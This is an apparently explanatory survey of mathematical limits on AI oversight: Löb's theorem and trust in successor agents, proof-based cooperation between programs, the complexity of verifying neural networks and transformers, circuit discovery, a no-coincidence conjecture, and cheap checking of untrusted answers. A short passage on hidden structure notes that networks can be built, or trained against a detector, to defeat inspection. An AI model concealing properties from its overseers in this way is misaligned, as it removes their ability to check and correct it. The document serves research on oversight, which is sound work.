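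A ring of three, in which A proves B consistent, B proves C consistent and C proves A consistent, also fails. By the same reasoning, B proves A consistent, so A and B prove each other consistent. Wolpert's prediction devices, by contrast, can form a ring of three.

If A and B prove exactly the same statements, neither can prove the other's consistency, because the other would then prove its own. This is the closest result in logic to the saying that no mind can understand its equal. But a reasoner can prove another's consistency without being stronger in every respect. *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem*, a page from McGill University, gives the example of PA with one extra axiom, "ZFC is consistent", where ZFC is ZF plus the axiom of choice. This theory proves ZFC's consistency in one line but proves almost nothing about infinite sets, and logicians count it as neither stronger nor weaker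 than ZFC. Because the proof assumes its conclusion, it wouldn't reassure anyone who doubted ZFC.

Two reasoners can't avoid the limit by agreeing to trust each other. Suppose two users of PA each adopt the axiom that the other's theory, including its new axiom, is consistent. Both theories are then inconsistent, so each proves that every plan is safe.

Two human mathematicians who work from ZF accept each other's theorems because they both believe the axioms, though neither can prove from ZF that the axioms never lead to a contradiction. An agent that acts only on proofs can't rely on a belief it hasn't proved.

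### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asked how such an agent could approve a successor. The difficulty comes from *Löb's theorem*, which Martin Löb published in 1955. It states that, for any theory T with enough arithmetic, if T proves "if T proves *p*, then *p* is true", then T proves *p*.

The theorem follows from Gödel's. Suppose that T proves "if T proves *p*, then *p* is true", and add "*p* is false" to its axioms. The enlarged theory proves that T has no proof of *p*. Adding "*p* is false" to T causes a contradiction only if T proves *p*, so the enlarged theory has in effect proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must then be inconsistent, so T proves *p*. A consistent theory can therefore prove that provability implies truth only for statements that it already proves.

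*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) works out what this means for an agent with three parts. A *fallback policy* supplies a default action, such as doing nothing. A clever but untrusted *suggester* proposes another action, along with a proof in T that the action's expected benefit is at least as great as the default's. A *verifier* checks the proof, and the agent takes the proposed action only if the proof is valid.

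Suppose the proposed action is to install a successor with the same three parts and the same theory T. Because the agent doesn't yet know what the successor will observe or do, it has to prove that any action the successor proves to be at least as good as the fallback really is at least as good. By Löb's theorem, if T proves this for every action, T also proves that every action is at least as good as the fallback. That would make the fallback the worst possible policy, which is normally false. The proof therefore fails, even if the successor is an exact copy of the agent.

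This is the *Löbian obstacle*. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) attributes the difficulty to delegation, which requires the agent to affirm in advance every judgement the second agent might make. The agent can still approve a successor whose actions it can foresee, such as a program that only ever presses one button, but it often can't foresee what a useful successor will do. MIRI's *New report* (2015) uses the term *Vingean principle* for the idea that an agent has to reason about smarter successors abstractly, because an agent that could predict their actions in detail would already be as smart as they are.

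Trying to remove the obstacle by giving the agent an axiom that its successors reason correctly makes T inconsistent and leads to what Yudkowsky called the *procrastination paradox*. An agent wants someone to press a button eventually and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, its successor will either press the button or find a proof that someone will press it later. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent waits. Every successor reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. The obstacle that blocks good successors also prevents this mistake. Fallenstein and Soares point out that an agent using plain ZFC can't complete the argument, so it presses the button.

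### Successors that are almost as strong

An agent can get around the obstacle by having each successor use a slightly weaker theory. The theories form a tower with ZFC at the bottom, and each theory above ZFC adds an axiom scheme stating that whatever the theory below it proves is true. An agent that starts seven levels above ZFC can approve a successor at level six, and so on. After seven rewrites it reaches ZFC and can't approve another successor this way.

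Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* describes an infinite chain of theories. Theory number *n* consists of PA and one axiom: "If *n* is not the code number of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then theory *n* + 1 is consistent." If ZFC is consistent, PA can decode any particular *n* and confirm that it is not the code number of such a proof, so every theory proves that the next one is consistent. No theory in the chain can rule out such a proof for all *n* at once, because that would amount to proving ZFC consistent.

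Each theory proves everything the next one does and a little more. But Fallenstein shows that from some point on they all have the same *proof-theoretic ordinal*, a standard measure of strength. By that measure, an agent and its millionth successor could be equally strong. Each agent in the chain approves its successor, but none approves an earlier agent, so the chain is consistent with the limit on mutual proof.

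An agent can trust its successor about statements of the form "this never happens" if it can prove that the successor's theory is consistent. If the successor proved that something never happens and it did happen, a finite check would confirm it. The successor's theory would then also prove that it happened, and so would be inconsistent. A goal such as "do not destroy the world" has this form if a computer could in principle simulate the world. "Someone eventually presses the button" does not have this form, so the chain doesn't justify the procrastinator's argument.

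Trust about more complex statements is harder to pass on. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had earlier built a chain of consistent theories in which each trusts the next on every statement, but these theories prove some falsehoods. *Incompleteness and Jump Hierarchies* (2019) reports that no such infinite chain exists for one much larger class of statements, which can refer to all sets of whole numbers, if the theories must be right about that class.

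The *Gödel machine*, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile, faces the same obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares found a further problem. A Gödel machine that declines a rewrite keeps using its current theory, which it can't prove consistent. If that theory is inconsistent, the machine could approve any action, possibly including the best one. So it can't prove that any rewrite would be strictly better than carrying on without it.

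An agent could reason with probabilities instead of proofs, which might be easier. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on his observation and sketches a proof that an agent choosing actions by their expected benefit won't strictly prefer to change how it will choose later. The agent needs to know only the rule it will follow, not the choices the rule will produce.

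The assumptions are strong, though. Each self-modification may change the agent's response to only one observation. The agent must also value its future choice as highly as if it already knew which option was best, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. Probability doesn't remove every paradox either, since an earlier probabilistic system fell into the procrastination paradox in nearly its original form.

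Another approach changes the logic. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which most game-theory models of agents use, become inconsistent once they can express sentences about themselves. The paper offers two replacements that avoid Löb's theorem. None of these proposals yet gives an agent justified trust in an equal on every kind of question with an amount of computation that a real machine could perform.

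### Cooperation between programs that read each other

Löb's theorem can also help equal reasoners. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who reason this way both defect and get 1 point each.

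Now suppose each player submits a program that can read the other program's source code before choosing. Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) called a pair of programs a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. One such pair is two copies of a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. The two copies cooperate, but adding even a harmless comment to one would make them defect against each other.

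A program could instead simulate its opponent and copy what it does. If both programs do this, each simulation contains another, without end. Caspar Oesterheld has proposed a program that avoids this by cooperating without simulating with some small probability, say one in a hundred, and otherwise simulating its opponent and copying the result. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after about a hundred levels on average, and both cooperate.

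Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a program that uses proof instead. *FairBot* searches for a proof in PA that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each seems to be waiting for the other to commit first. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, and all of them got it wrong at first.

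In fact both cooperate. Let *A* be "the first FairBot cooperates" and *B* be "the second FairBot cooperates", and write □ for "PA proves that". The proof, which goes back to Vladimir Slepnev, takes two lines:

1. The code of the two programs shows that □*A* → *B* and □*B* → *A*. A proof of "*A* and *B*" would supply a proof of each, so PA proves □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*).
2. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves "*A* and *B*".

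Each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and so cooperates. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives the proof for identical programs, where one statement is enough.

The FairBots have proved one fact about each other's behaviour. Gödel's theorem still prevents them from proving each other consistent. They don't need to share a programming language or even a theory for their proofs to work. One could use PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, and the other PA with the added axiom that it isn't. Those theories contradict each other, but the proof needs only what they have in common.

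A false axiom is still dangerous. In Barasz and colleagues' idealised setting, where agents are formulas of arithmetic, an opponent that cooperates only if PA is inconsistent will defect. The FairBot with the false axiom will "prove" that this opponent cooperates, so it will cooperate and be exploited.

Another weakness of FairBot is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, when it could have defected and received a payoff of 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed *PrudentBot*, which cooperates only if it also finds a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot has to look for this second proof in a stronger theory, PA plus "PA is consistent". PA alone can't prove that FairBot defects against a constant defector, because it can't prove that PA contains no false proof of the defector's cooperation.

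FairBot's proof search has no limit in this version. Critch gave each FairBot a maximum proof length of *k* characters and proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Suppose a theory proves, for every *k*, that if some statement *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) characters, then *p*(*k*) is true. If *f* grows fast enough, the theory proves *p*(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold. Two FairBots therefore cooperate if both their limits are large enough. The limits can differ, so cooperation doesn't require equal capacity.

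The capacity required may still be large. An agent that searches for a proof by trying every text of up to *k* characters has 2³⁰⁰ candidates at a length of only 300, even with a two-letter alphabet. A practical agent would have to construct the proof directly, or receive it from its opponent and only check it. Exact access to source code is easier to arrange, and Critch calls it trivial for computer systems. But each agent also needs assurance that the code it read is the code that will run. The proof also starts from a short rule visible in the program. A neural network's weights contain no such rule, although engineers could put one in ordinary code around the network.

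### Oracles that toss a coin

Both players can get what they want in a game of cooperation, but not in matching pennies, the game in Wolpert's proof, because Alice wants the coins to match and Bob wants them to differ. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes a way for Alice and Bob to reason about each other without contradiction.

An *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program could settle. A *reflective oracle* answers questions about programs that may toss coins and consult the same oracle. Each question has the form "Does this program output 'yes' with a probability greater than *p*?" For a program that always finishes, the oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is greater than *p* and "no" if it is less. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

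That freedom defeats the diagonal argument. A program can ask the oracle whether its own output will be "yes" with a probability greater than one half, and then do the opposite. Any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs "yes" exactly half the time, and at that probability the oracle may answer randomly.

In matching pennies, Alice asks whether Bob will show heads with probability greater than one half, and shows heads if the answer is "yes". Bob asks the same about Alice, and shows tails if the answer is "yes".

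- If Bob's probability of heads were above one half, the oracle would answer "yes" to Alice, and she would always show heads. The oracle would then answer "yes" to Bob, who would always show tails, so his probability of heads would be zero.
- If it were below one half, Alice would always show tails. The oracle would answer "no" to Bob, and he would always show heads.
- So Bob's probability must be exactly one half. Since he acts on the oracle's answer about Alice, that answer must be random, which the rules allow only if her probability is one half too.

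The oracle therefore answers both players by flipping a fair coin, and each wins half the time. This is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Alice's and Bob's beliefs about each other's probabilities are exactly correct, but neither can predict which side of the coin the other will show, so the result doesn't contradict Wolpert's theorem.

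Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle to treat players as ordinary parts of the world, with no special status in the description of a game. But nobody can build the oracle, because it must answer questions even about programs that might never finish, and be right about those that do finish, which no ordinary program can do.

### Learning to predict an equal

Unlike Alice and Bob, who could read each other's programs, most players have to learn about an opponent by watching it. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players who update their beliefs by the rules of probability will eventually play something close to a Nash equilibrium, if each starts by giving some probability to what the others will actually do. Game theorists call this condition a *grain of truth*.

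It is harder than it sounds for two reasoners to each include the other's actual strategy among the possibilities they consider. Suppose two people play rock, paper, scissors, and each believes the other picks moves with fixed probabilities. A player who has mostly seen rock will play paper. Both players are then adapting to what they see, which neither thought the other could do. If they add adaptive strategies to their lists of possibilities, the best responses become more complicated and may again be missing from the lists. If they include all computable strategies, the best response to such beliefs may not be computable. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* describes the broader problem, in which the real world is not among the hypotheses an agent can consider.

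Jan Leike and colleagues found a class of strategies that contains the best responses to its own members, in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). The class consists of the strategies that a program can carry out with the help of a reflective oracle. A player with this oracle can consider every strategy in the class, including those of players who are considering the player in return. The construction works because all the players belong to the same class and each assumes that the others do.

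*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth et al., 2025) extends this to any game whose rules a computer could follow, whether or not the players know the rules at the start. Some reflective oracles are *limit computable*, meaning that a program can produce a series of provisional answers that eventually settle on the right one. This brings the construction a little closer to a real machine, since the program can be stopped at any time for its current best guess. But in general there is no way to tell when an answer has settled, so a player with a deadline may act on one that is still wrong.

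Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify a further assumption, that all the players use the same oracle. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a road with no rule about sides. Each asks an oracle whether the other will keep left, and plans to keep left if the answer is "yes" and right if it is "no". One reflective oracle can answer "yes" to both drivers, and another can answer "no" to both. The drivers pass safely if they both use the same one, but collide if they use different ones. So the players must already agree on something they can't work out from the game alone.

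Even with a shared oracle, players who learn in Kalai and Lehrer's sense come to predict each other well only along the actual course of play. They may remain wrong about what the other would do in situations that never arise.

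## How much computation it takes to analyse a finite network

A deployed language model has finite precision and reads a limited amount of text, so Rice's theorem doesn't rule out analysing it by trying every possible input. But there are far too many inputs to try. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, possible prompts of 1,000 words. If each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe had been a computer checking a trillion prompts a second since the Big Bang, they would have checked about 10¹¹⁰ by now.

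An examiner with 100,000 times the computing power could check prompts only one word longer in the same time. So for exhaustive search, it makes little difference whether the network is the examiner's equal or much weaker. Reaching a conclusion about how a large network behaves on every input requires a better method than testing each one, and complexity theorists study when such methods exist.

### What NP-hard means

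Complexity theorists call a method efficient, or *polynomial-time*, if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that have an efficient method. The class NP contains those for which every "yes" answer has evidence that someone could check efficiently. For example, finding out whether a school can fit all its lessons into a week may be very hard, but checking a finished timetable is quick.

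A problem is *NP-hard* if an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for every problem in NP. It is *NP-complete* if it is also in NP. As of December 2026, nobody has proved whether P equals NP. Most complexity theorists expect it doesn't. If they are right, no efficient method can solve every instance of an NP-hard problem.

### Verifying small feedforward networks

In a *feedforward* network, numbers pass through the layers once, from input to output. Many such networks use *ReLU* nodes, which add up their weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues asked how hard it is to determine whether any input in a permitted range makes a given network produce an output in a specified range. An overseer would specify dangerous outputs and hope that no permitted input produces one.

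Katz and colleagues concluded that the problem is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, agreed but found mistakes in the proof. For example, one component was supposed to accept only inputs close to 0 or 1, but it also accepted everything in between.

Their repaired proof shows how to turn a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle has *n* variables, each either true or false, and a list of clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Solving it means making every clause true at once, which is a standard NP-complete problem. In one version of the proof, the network has an input *x*ᵢ between 0 and 1 for each variable, and it computes

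output = Σᵢ |*x*ᵢ − ½| − Σⱼ ReLU(1 − *s*ⱼ).

Here *s*ⱼ is the sum of the three inputs in clause *j*, with *x* replaced by 1 − *x* wherever the variable is negated.

1. Each term |*x*ᵢ − ½| is at most ½, and reaches ½ only if *x*ᵢ is exactly 0 or 1. The first sum is therefore at most *n*/2.
2. If all the inputs are 0 or 1, a clause subtracts nothing when at least one of its three conditions holds, and subtracts 1 when none does.
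3. The output can therefore reach *n*/2 exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

Two ReLU nodes can compute each |*x*ᵢ − ½|, so a puzzle with 300 variables and 1,200 clauses needs a single hidden layer of 1,800 nodes. Verification is therefore hard even for networks with one hidden layer. It is also hard without finely tuned weights, since Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem remains NP-hard when the weights take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number.

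The difficulty comes from the number of ReLU nodes. Each node is either on or off, and once an examiner has guessed which nodes are on, the rest is a linear problem that standard methods solve quickly. But *k* nodes can have up to 2ᵏ on-off patterns. If *k* is below a fixed limit, the whole problem can be solved in polynomial time.

An examiner can avoid this search by calculating limits on the output instead of its exact range. *Interval bound propagation* calculates lower and upper limits on each node's value, one layer at a time. It takes little more computation than running the network, and it never approves a bad network. But it ignores how the values of different nodes are related. If two nodes both output *x*, which lies between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but the method gives a range of −1 to 1. It therefore often fails to approve a good network.

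### Deciding what a transformer can output

Most large language models are *transformers*, networks in which each position in a text can draw on information from other positions. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied transformers that read a whole text and classify it, as a spam filter does. They asked whether any text makes a given transformer output 1. For idealised transformers that can read texts of any length, this question is undecidable.

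Limiting the length of the text makes the problem decidable. It is NP-complete if the examiner's allowed time can grow with the length limit as well as the size of the transformer. Anyone can check a "yes" answer by running the transformer on the text that supports it. If the allowed time depends instead on the number of digits in the length limit, the problem is complete for a harder class, NEXPTIME. A limit of a million words takes only seven digits to write, but just reading a text of that length takes a million steps.

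*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies transformers that take text of any length but store each value in a fixed number of bits. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text at all is EXPSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether two of them accept the same texts. This means both problems are among the hardest that a computer can solve with memory that grows exponentially with the size of the input. The time hierarchy theorem guarantees that some problems in EXPSPACE have no efficient method, so these two are intractable even if P equals NP.

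Their proof uses a transformer that can count to 2 to the power of 2ᴺ while its size grows only polynomially with *N*. For *N* = 10, that number has 309 digits. The shortest text that such a transformer accepts can be about that many symbols long, so no real system could read it. The NP-completeness result is the relevant one for a deployed model with a limited input length.

These theorems apply to methods that always give a correct answer. Sälzer and colleagues point out that existing tools for verifying transformers are incomplete, so the theorems don't apply to them directly. As with feedforward networks, an examiner can save computation by accepting "don't know" as an answer.

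### Finding circuits

Interpretability researchers often look for a *circuit*, a group of neurons that can produce some behaviour without the rest of the network. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, worked out how hard it is to find circuits in feedforward networks, which are also a component of transformers. The table gives some of their results.

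| What the examiner looks for | On given inputs | On all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| At most *u* neurons that reproduce the network's output by themselves | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| At most *u* neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| At most *k* neurons that carry the output of one run into another when the examiner copies their activity across | NP-complete | NP-hard |
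| At most *k* neurons that include at least one from every circuit sufficient for the behaviour | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| A working circuit and one neuron that it cannot do without | Polynomial | Unknown |
| Neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another | Polynomial | Unknown |

The class Σ₂ᵖ covers questions such as whether there is a small circuit that matches the network on every input. Checking that a proposed circuit does this can be hard, so the circuit is not the quickly checkable evidence that NP requires. Adolfi and colleagues think this helps explain why circuits that match a network on test data often fail on other inputs.

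For the first four tasks, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the best possible size, or one as close to that size, in percentage terms, as the examiner likes. Allowing the method a small chance of error, in any of three standard senses, doesn't make these tasks easy, and neither does making the network shallow. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, had already proved similar results for explaining a cognitive system from its physical parts.

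Finding a circuit takes less computation if the circuit doesn't have to be the smallest. To find a working circuit with at least one essential neuron, an examiner can delete neurons one at a time until the output changes, then restore the last one. This takes at most one run per neuron, but the circuit may still contain thousands of neurons it doesn't need. Adolfi and colleagues argue that a widely used automatic method, which removes components that have little effect, finds circuits of roughly this kind. Such a circuit may be good enough for a working explanation, which can include unnecessary parts, but finding it doesn't show that it is the smallest or that no other circuit could take over if engineers removed it.

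### A claimed trilemma for certifying alignment

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, combines hardness results like these to argue that no method of certifying AI systems can be sound, complete and efficient at once, so any efficient method must approve some misaligned systems or reject some aligned ones. She accepts that deployed language models are finite and bases her argument about them on NP-hardness instead of Rice's theorem.

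She presents two separate barriers. First, a sound and complete method has to solve an NP-hard problem, so it can't be efficient unless P = NP. Second, an efficient method can try only a limited number of inputs. As in Arvan's argument about testing, a misaligned system could behave just like an aligned one on all those inputs, so the method would give both systems the same verdict and be wrong about one.

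The second argument contains a mistake. Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself, but her proof assumes that it can only observe outputs. In her own example, a system receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is greater than a threshold θ. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. However many numbers an examiner tries, some threshold just above 0.05 gives the same results as a threshold of exactly 0.05. But a verifier with access to the system can read θ.

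She also claims that the second barrier would remain even if P equalled NP. But an efficient method would then exist for the problem Katz and colleagues studied. It would work from the weights and give correct verdicts about all permitted inputs without sampling them.

The first barrier holds for only some non-trivial properties, meaning those that some networks have and others lack. For example, an examiner can run a network once to check whether it outputs 1 when every input is zero. Rice's theorem covers all non-trivial semantic properties of programs, but no similar theorem covers all properties of finite networks. Like Rice's theorem, the first barrier limits only methods that must judge every network in a large class, so it does not rule out a proof about one network.

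Agarwal also trained a network with two inputs and 32 ReLU nodes to output at least 0.5 throughout a square of inputs. Interval bound propagation confirmed this for a smaller square covering 49 per cent of the area, but failed at 64 per cent and above. The failure shows only that the method is weak, though Agarwal takes it as confirmation of the trilemma. Each ReLU node switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines divide a square into at most 529 regions. Within each region the network is linear, so its lowest output is at a corner. A computer could check every corner almost instantly and settle whether the output ever falls below 0.5.

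Her practical advice doesn't depend on the second barrier. She recommends that anyone making a safety claim state which inputs and specification it covers, and which of the three requirements it gives up.

### Why trained networks may be easier, or not

NP-hardness proofs show that some networks are hard to analyse. The networks in these proofs encode logic puzzles, which people don't train networks to do. Exact methods often solve large logic puzzles that arise in practice, even though the general problem is NP-complete. Similarly, training may produce networks with regularities that make analysis easier, and researchers have found compact proofs about a few small trained networks.

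Adolfi and colleagues accept that this is possible but think the evidence so far is against it, because methods for finding circuits often disagree with one another or produce circuits that don't behave like the network. That evidence is fairly weak, because an efficient method could still exist even though current methods fail on real networks.

A better reason to expect some hard questions about capable systems is that these systems can check solutions to hard problems. Suppose that a language model can reliably check whether a timetable meets a school's requirements. Whether any prompt will make the model approve a timetable for a particular school then depends on whether a suitable timetable exists. That can be extremely hard to determine, even though the model is working properly and its designers did nothing unusual. The more kinds of solution a model can check, the more questions of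 this sort there are about it.

An overseer seldom needs those answers, though. Finding out whether the model will help with a crime, for example, doesn't require knowing whether a school can fit in all its lessons. It matters more whether the specific dangerous behaviour depends on an equally hard problem, and the general theorems don't settle that.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that looks for mathematical explanations of neural networks, has proposed a reason for optimism. Its argument starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that if an outrageous coincidence seems to occur in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11 per cent of the digits of π were 3s instead of the expected 10 per cent, mathematicians would look for an explanation and expect to find one.

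In 2025, the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turned a version of this idea into a precise conjecture about circuits made of logic gates, not groups of neurons. Each circuit *C* takes 3*n* bits as input, outputs 3*n* bits, and is *reversible*, meaning that different inputs always produce different outputs. Let P(*C*) be the property that no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros.

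A random circuit is very unlikely to have this property. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in *n* zeros, and each has roughly a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of giving an output that does too. If we treat the outputs as independent, the chance that none of them does is

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For *n* = 10, that is less than one in 10⁴⁴⁴. Some circuits do have the property for a simple reason, such as one that reverses every bit, which turns the final zeros into ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has a reason that a computer could check. Formally, there is a polynomial-time verifier V that receives *C* and a string of advice π, such that:

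- for every *C* that has the property, V accepts some π whose length is polynomial in the size of *C*;
- for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, V accepts no π at all.

The 99 per cent figure allows V to make mistakes. If V had to be right about every circuit, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that "no" answers to problems in NP always have short proofs, just as "yes" answers do. Most complexity theorists doubt this.

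The advice can therefore be weaker than a proof. Suppose that a circuit leaves its first *n* bits alone and thoroughly scrambles the other 2*n*. Whether an output ends in *n* zeros then depends only on the scrambled bits, and 2ⁿ of their possible starting settings end in *n* zeros. Each of these settings has about a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of producing an output that also ends in *n* zeros, so about 37 per cent of such circuits have the property by chance. V must accept all of these, but the untouched bits may be the only structure the advice can use, in which case V will probably also accept many circuits without the property. An overseer using such a verifier would learn that there is good reason to expect some behaviour, but not that it is certain.

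The Alignment Research Center sees a trained network's success as a similar kind of coincidence, since a random network would almost never predict text so well. If true, the conjecture would support the belief that every trained network has a full explanation, but would not prove it. The explanation might be as long as the weights and incomprehensible to a person. The conjecture is also only that suitable advice exists, not that anyone could find it.

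There is little direct evidence for or against the conjecture. Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center reports that small circuits with the property had an obvious structure in some experiments, but structure is also easiest to see in small circuits. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* proves that, with one extra assumption, the conjecture implies stronger versions of itself. By November 2026 the center had not announced a proof or a refutation.

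Researchers at the Alignment Research Center have made more progress on a related goal. Their *Competing with sampling* proposes that an algorithm with a good explanation of a network should be able to estimate its average output at least as accurately as running it on random inputs for the same amount of time. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a chance of one in a million. An examiner who knows this can estimate each chance separately and multiply them, which takes a few million trials, whereas waiting to observe the catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸. This method depends on the events being independent, which the examiner has to learn from the network's structure.

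*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) achieves this goal for wide feedforward networks with random weights. The method calculates how the average, spread and other features of the network's internal values change from layer to layer, without running any sample inputs. But these networks are untrained, so the result does not address the hard part, which is finding and using the structure that training creates. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), the Alignment Research Center acknowledged that its researchers did not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of that kind, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

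### Hidden structure and complicated structure

Cryptography makes it possible to build a network with a property that nobody can feasibly find by inspecting the network. This is compatible with the no-coincidence conjecture, because a short explanation of the property can exist even if finding that explanation would take an infeasible amount of computation.

A network may be hard to understand because training combined many useful tricks without keeping them separate, so an examiner who fails to understand an ordinary network has no reason to conclude that somebody has hidden something in it. Better tools and more computing time can help with this kind of complexity, and engineers can also train a new network that is easier to analyse. These measures help much less if someone has designed the network to defeat inspection.

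Engineers who repeatedly adjust a network to satisfy a detector may also unintentionally produce weights that fool it. The Alignment Research Center plans to deal with both deliberate and accidental concealment by watching the training process and recording each new structure as it forms. That would require access to training from the beginning, which someone who receives only the finished weights does not have.

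## How a weaker checker can verify a stronger system's answers

An overseer who can't analyse a network may still be able to check its answers. For some kinds of answer, checking takes far less computing time than producing the answer, and the checker doesn't have to trust the system or know how it works.

### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

A *matrix* is a table of numbers. To multiply two matrices A and B with *n* rows and *n* columns each, a computer takes every row of A with every column of B, multiplies their numbers in pairs and adds up the results. The product has *n*² entries and each takes *n* multiplications, so the textbook method needs *n*³ multiplications, or a trillion when *n* = 10,000.

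Suppose that a powerful computer nobody trusts returns a matrix C and claims that it is the product of A and B. In the late 1970s, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check this without redoing the work:

1. Toss a coin *n* times to get a column *r* of *n* zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by *r*, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by *r*.
4. Accept C if the two final columns are the same.

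This check multiplies a matrix by a column three times, using *n*² multiplications each time, or 300 million in all for *n* = 10,000. The resulting columns always match if C is correct and differ at least half the time if it is wrong.

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the computer's answer C has 51 in place of 50. There are four possible columns *r*. With (0, 0) and (1, 0), the check misses the mistake because C's second column is multiplied by 0. The check finds the mistake with (1, 1) and with (0, 1), where the correct result is (22, 50) but C gives (22, 51).

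The same holds for any size. Suppose that C has a wrong entry in row *i* and column *j*, and that the checker has tossed for every digit of *r* except the *j*th. Changing that digit from 0 to 1 changes the mismatch in row *i* by the size of the error, so the mismatch can't be zero for both values. At least one of the two equally likely values therefore exposes the mistake. With fresh coin tosses each round, the chance that a wrong matrix passes all 20 rounds is at most 1 in 2²⁰, less than one in a million. This holds however capable the other computer is, as long as it must fix C before the checker tosses the coins.

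Until recently, multiplying two matrices might have turned out to take almost as few operations as checking the result. In 1969, Volker Strassen reduced the exponent of *n* in the number of operations needed to multiply two *n* by *n* matrices from 3 to about 2.81. Later methods reduced it to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2. But in November 2026 OpenAI released a proof that it is exactly 9/4, which Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). According to OpenAI's paper, the task takes at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for every *n*, even if additions aren't counted.

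This lower bound implies that checking takes less computation than multiplying once the matrices are large enough. The checker can also replace the 20 rounds with one by choosing each entry of *r* from a million numbers instead of two, which leaves an error chance of at most one in a million. That round takes 3*n*² multiplications, which is below OpenAI's lower bound for every *n* greater than 6⁴ = 1,296. The advantage is larger in practice because the multiplication methods with the lowest exponents are too unwieldy for real computers.

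### Questioning a prover that nobody trusts

Someone who can't tell two wines apart can still test whether a friend can by secretly pouring one and asking which it is. A friend who keeps getting it right must be able to taste a difference. Computer scientists turned this kind of test into the theory of *interactive proofs* in the 1980s. In these proofs, a *verifier* with limited computing time questions a *prover* with unlimited computing time and can't assume the prover is honest.

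One such test concerns graphs, which are sets of dots with lines between some of them. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if relabelling the dots of one turns it into the other. It is easy to prove that two graphs are isomorphic by showing the relabelling, but harder to prove that they aren't. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six dots and six lines, with two lines at every dot, yet no relabelling turns one into the other. With thousands of dots, the difference can be much harder to see. A prover can convince a verifier of it as follows:

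1. The verifier secretly picks one of the two graphs by tossing a coin.
2. The verifier shuffles the labels of its dots at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover has to answer which graph it came from.

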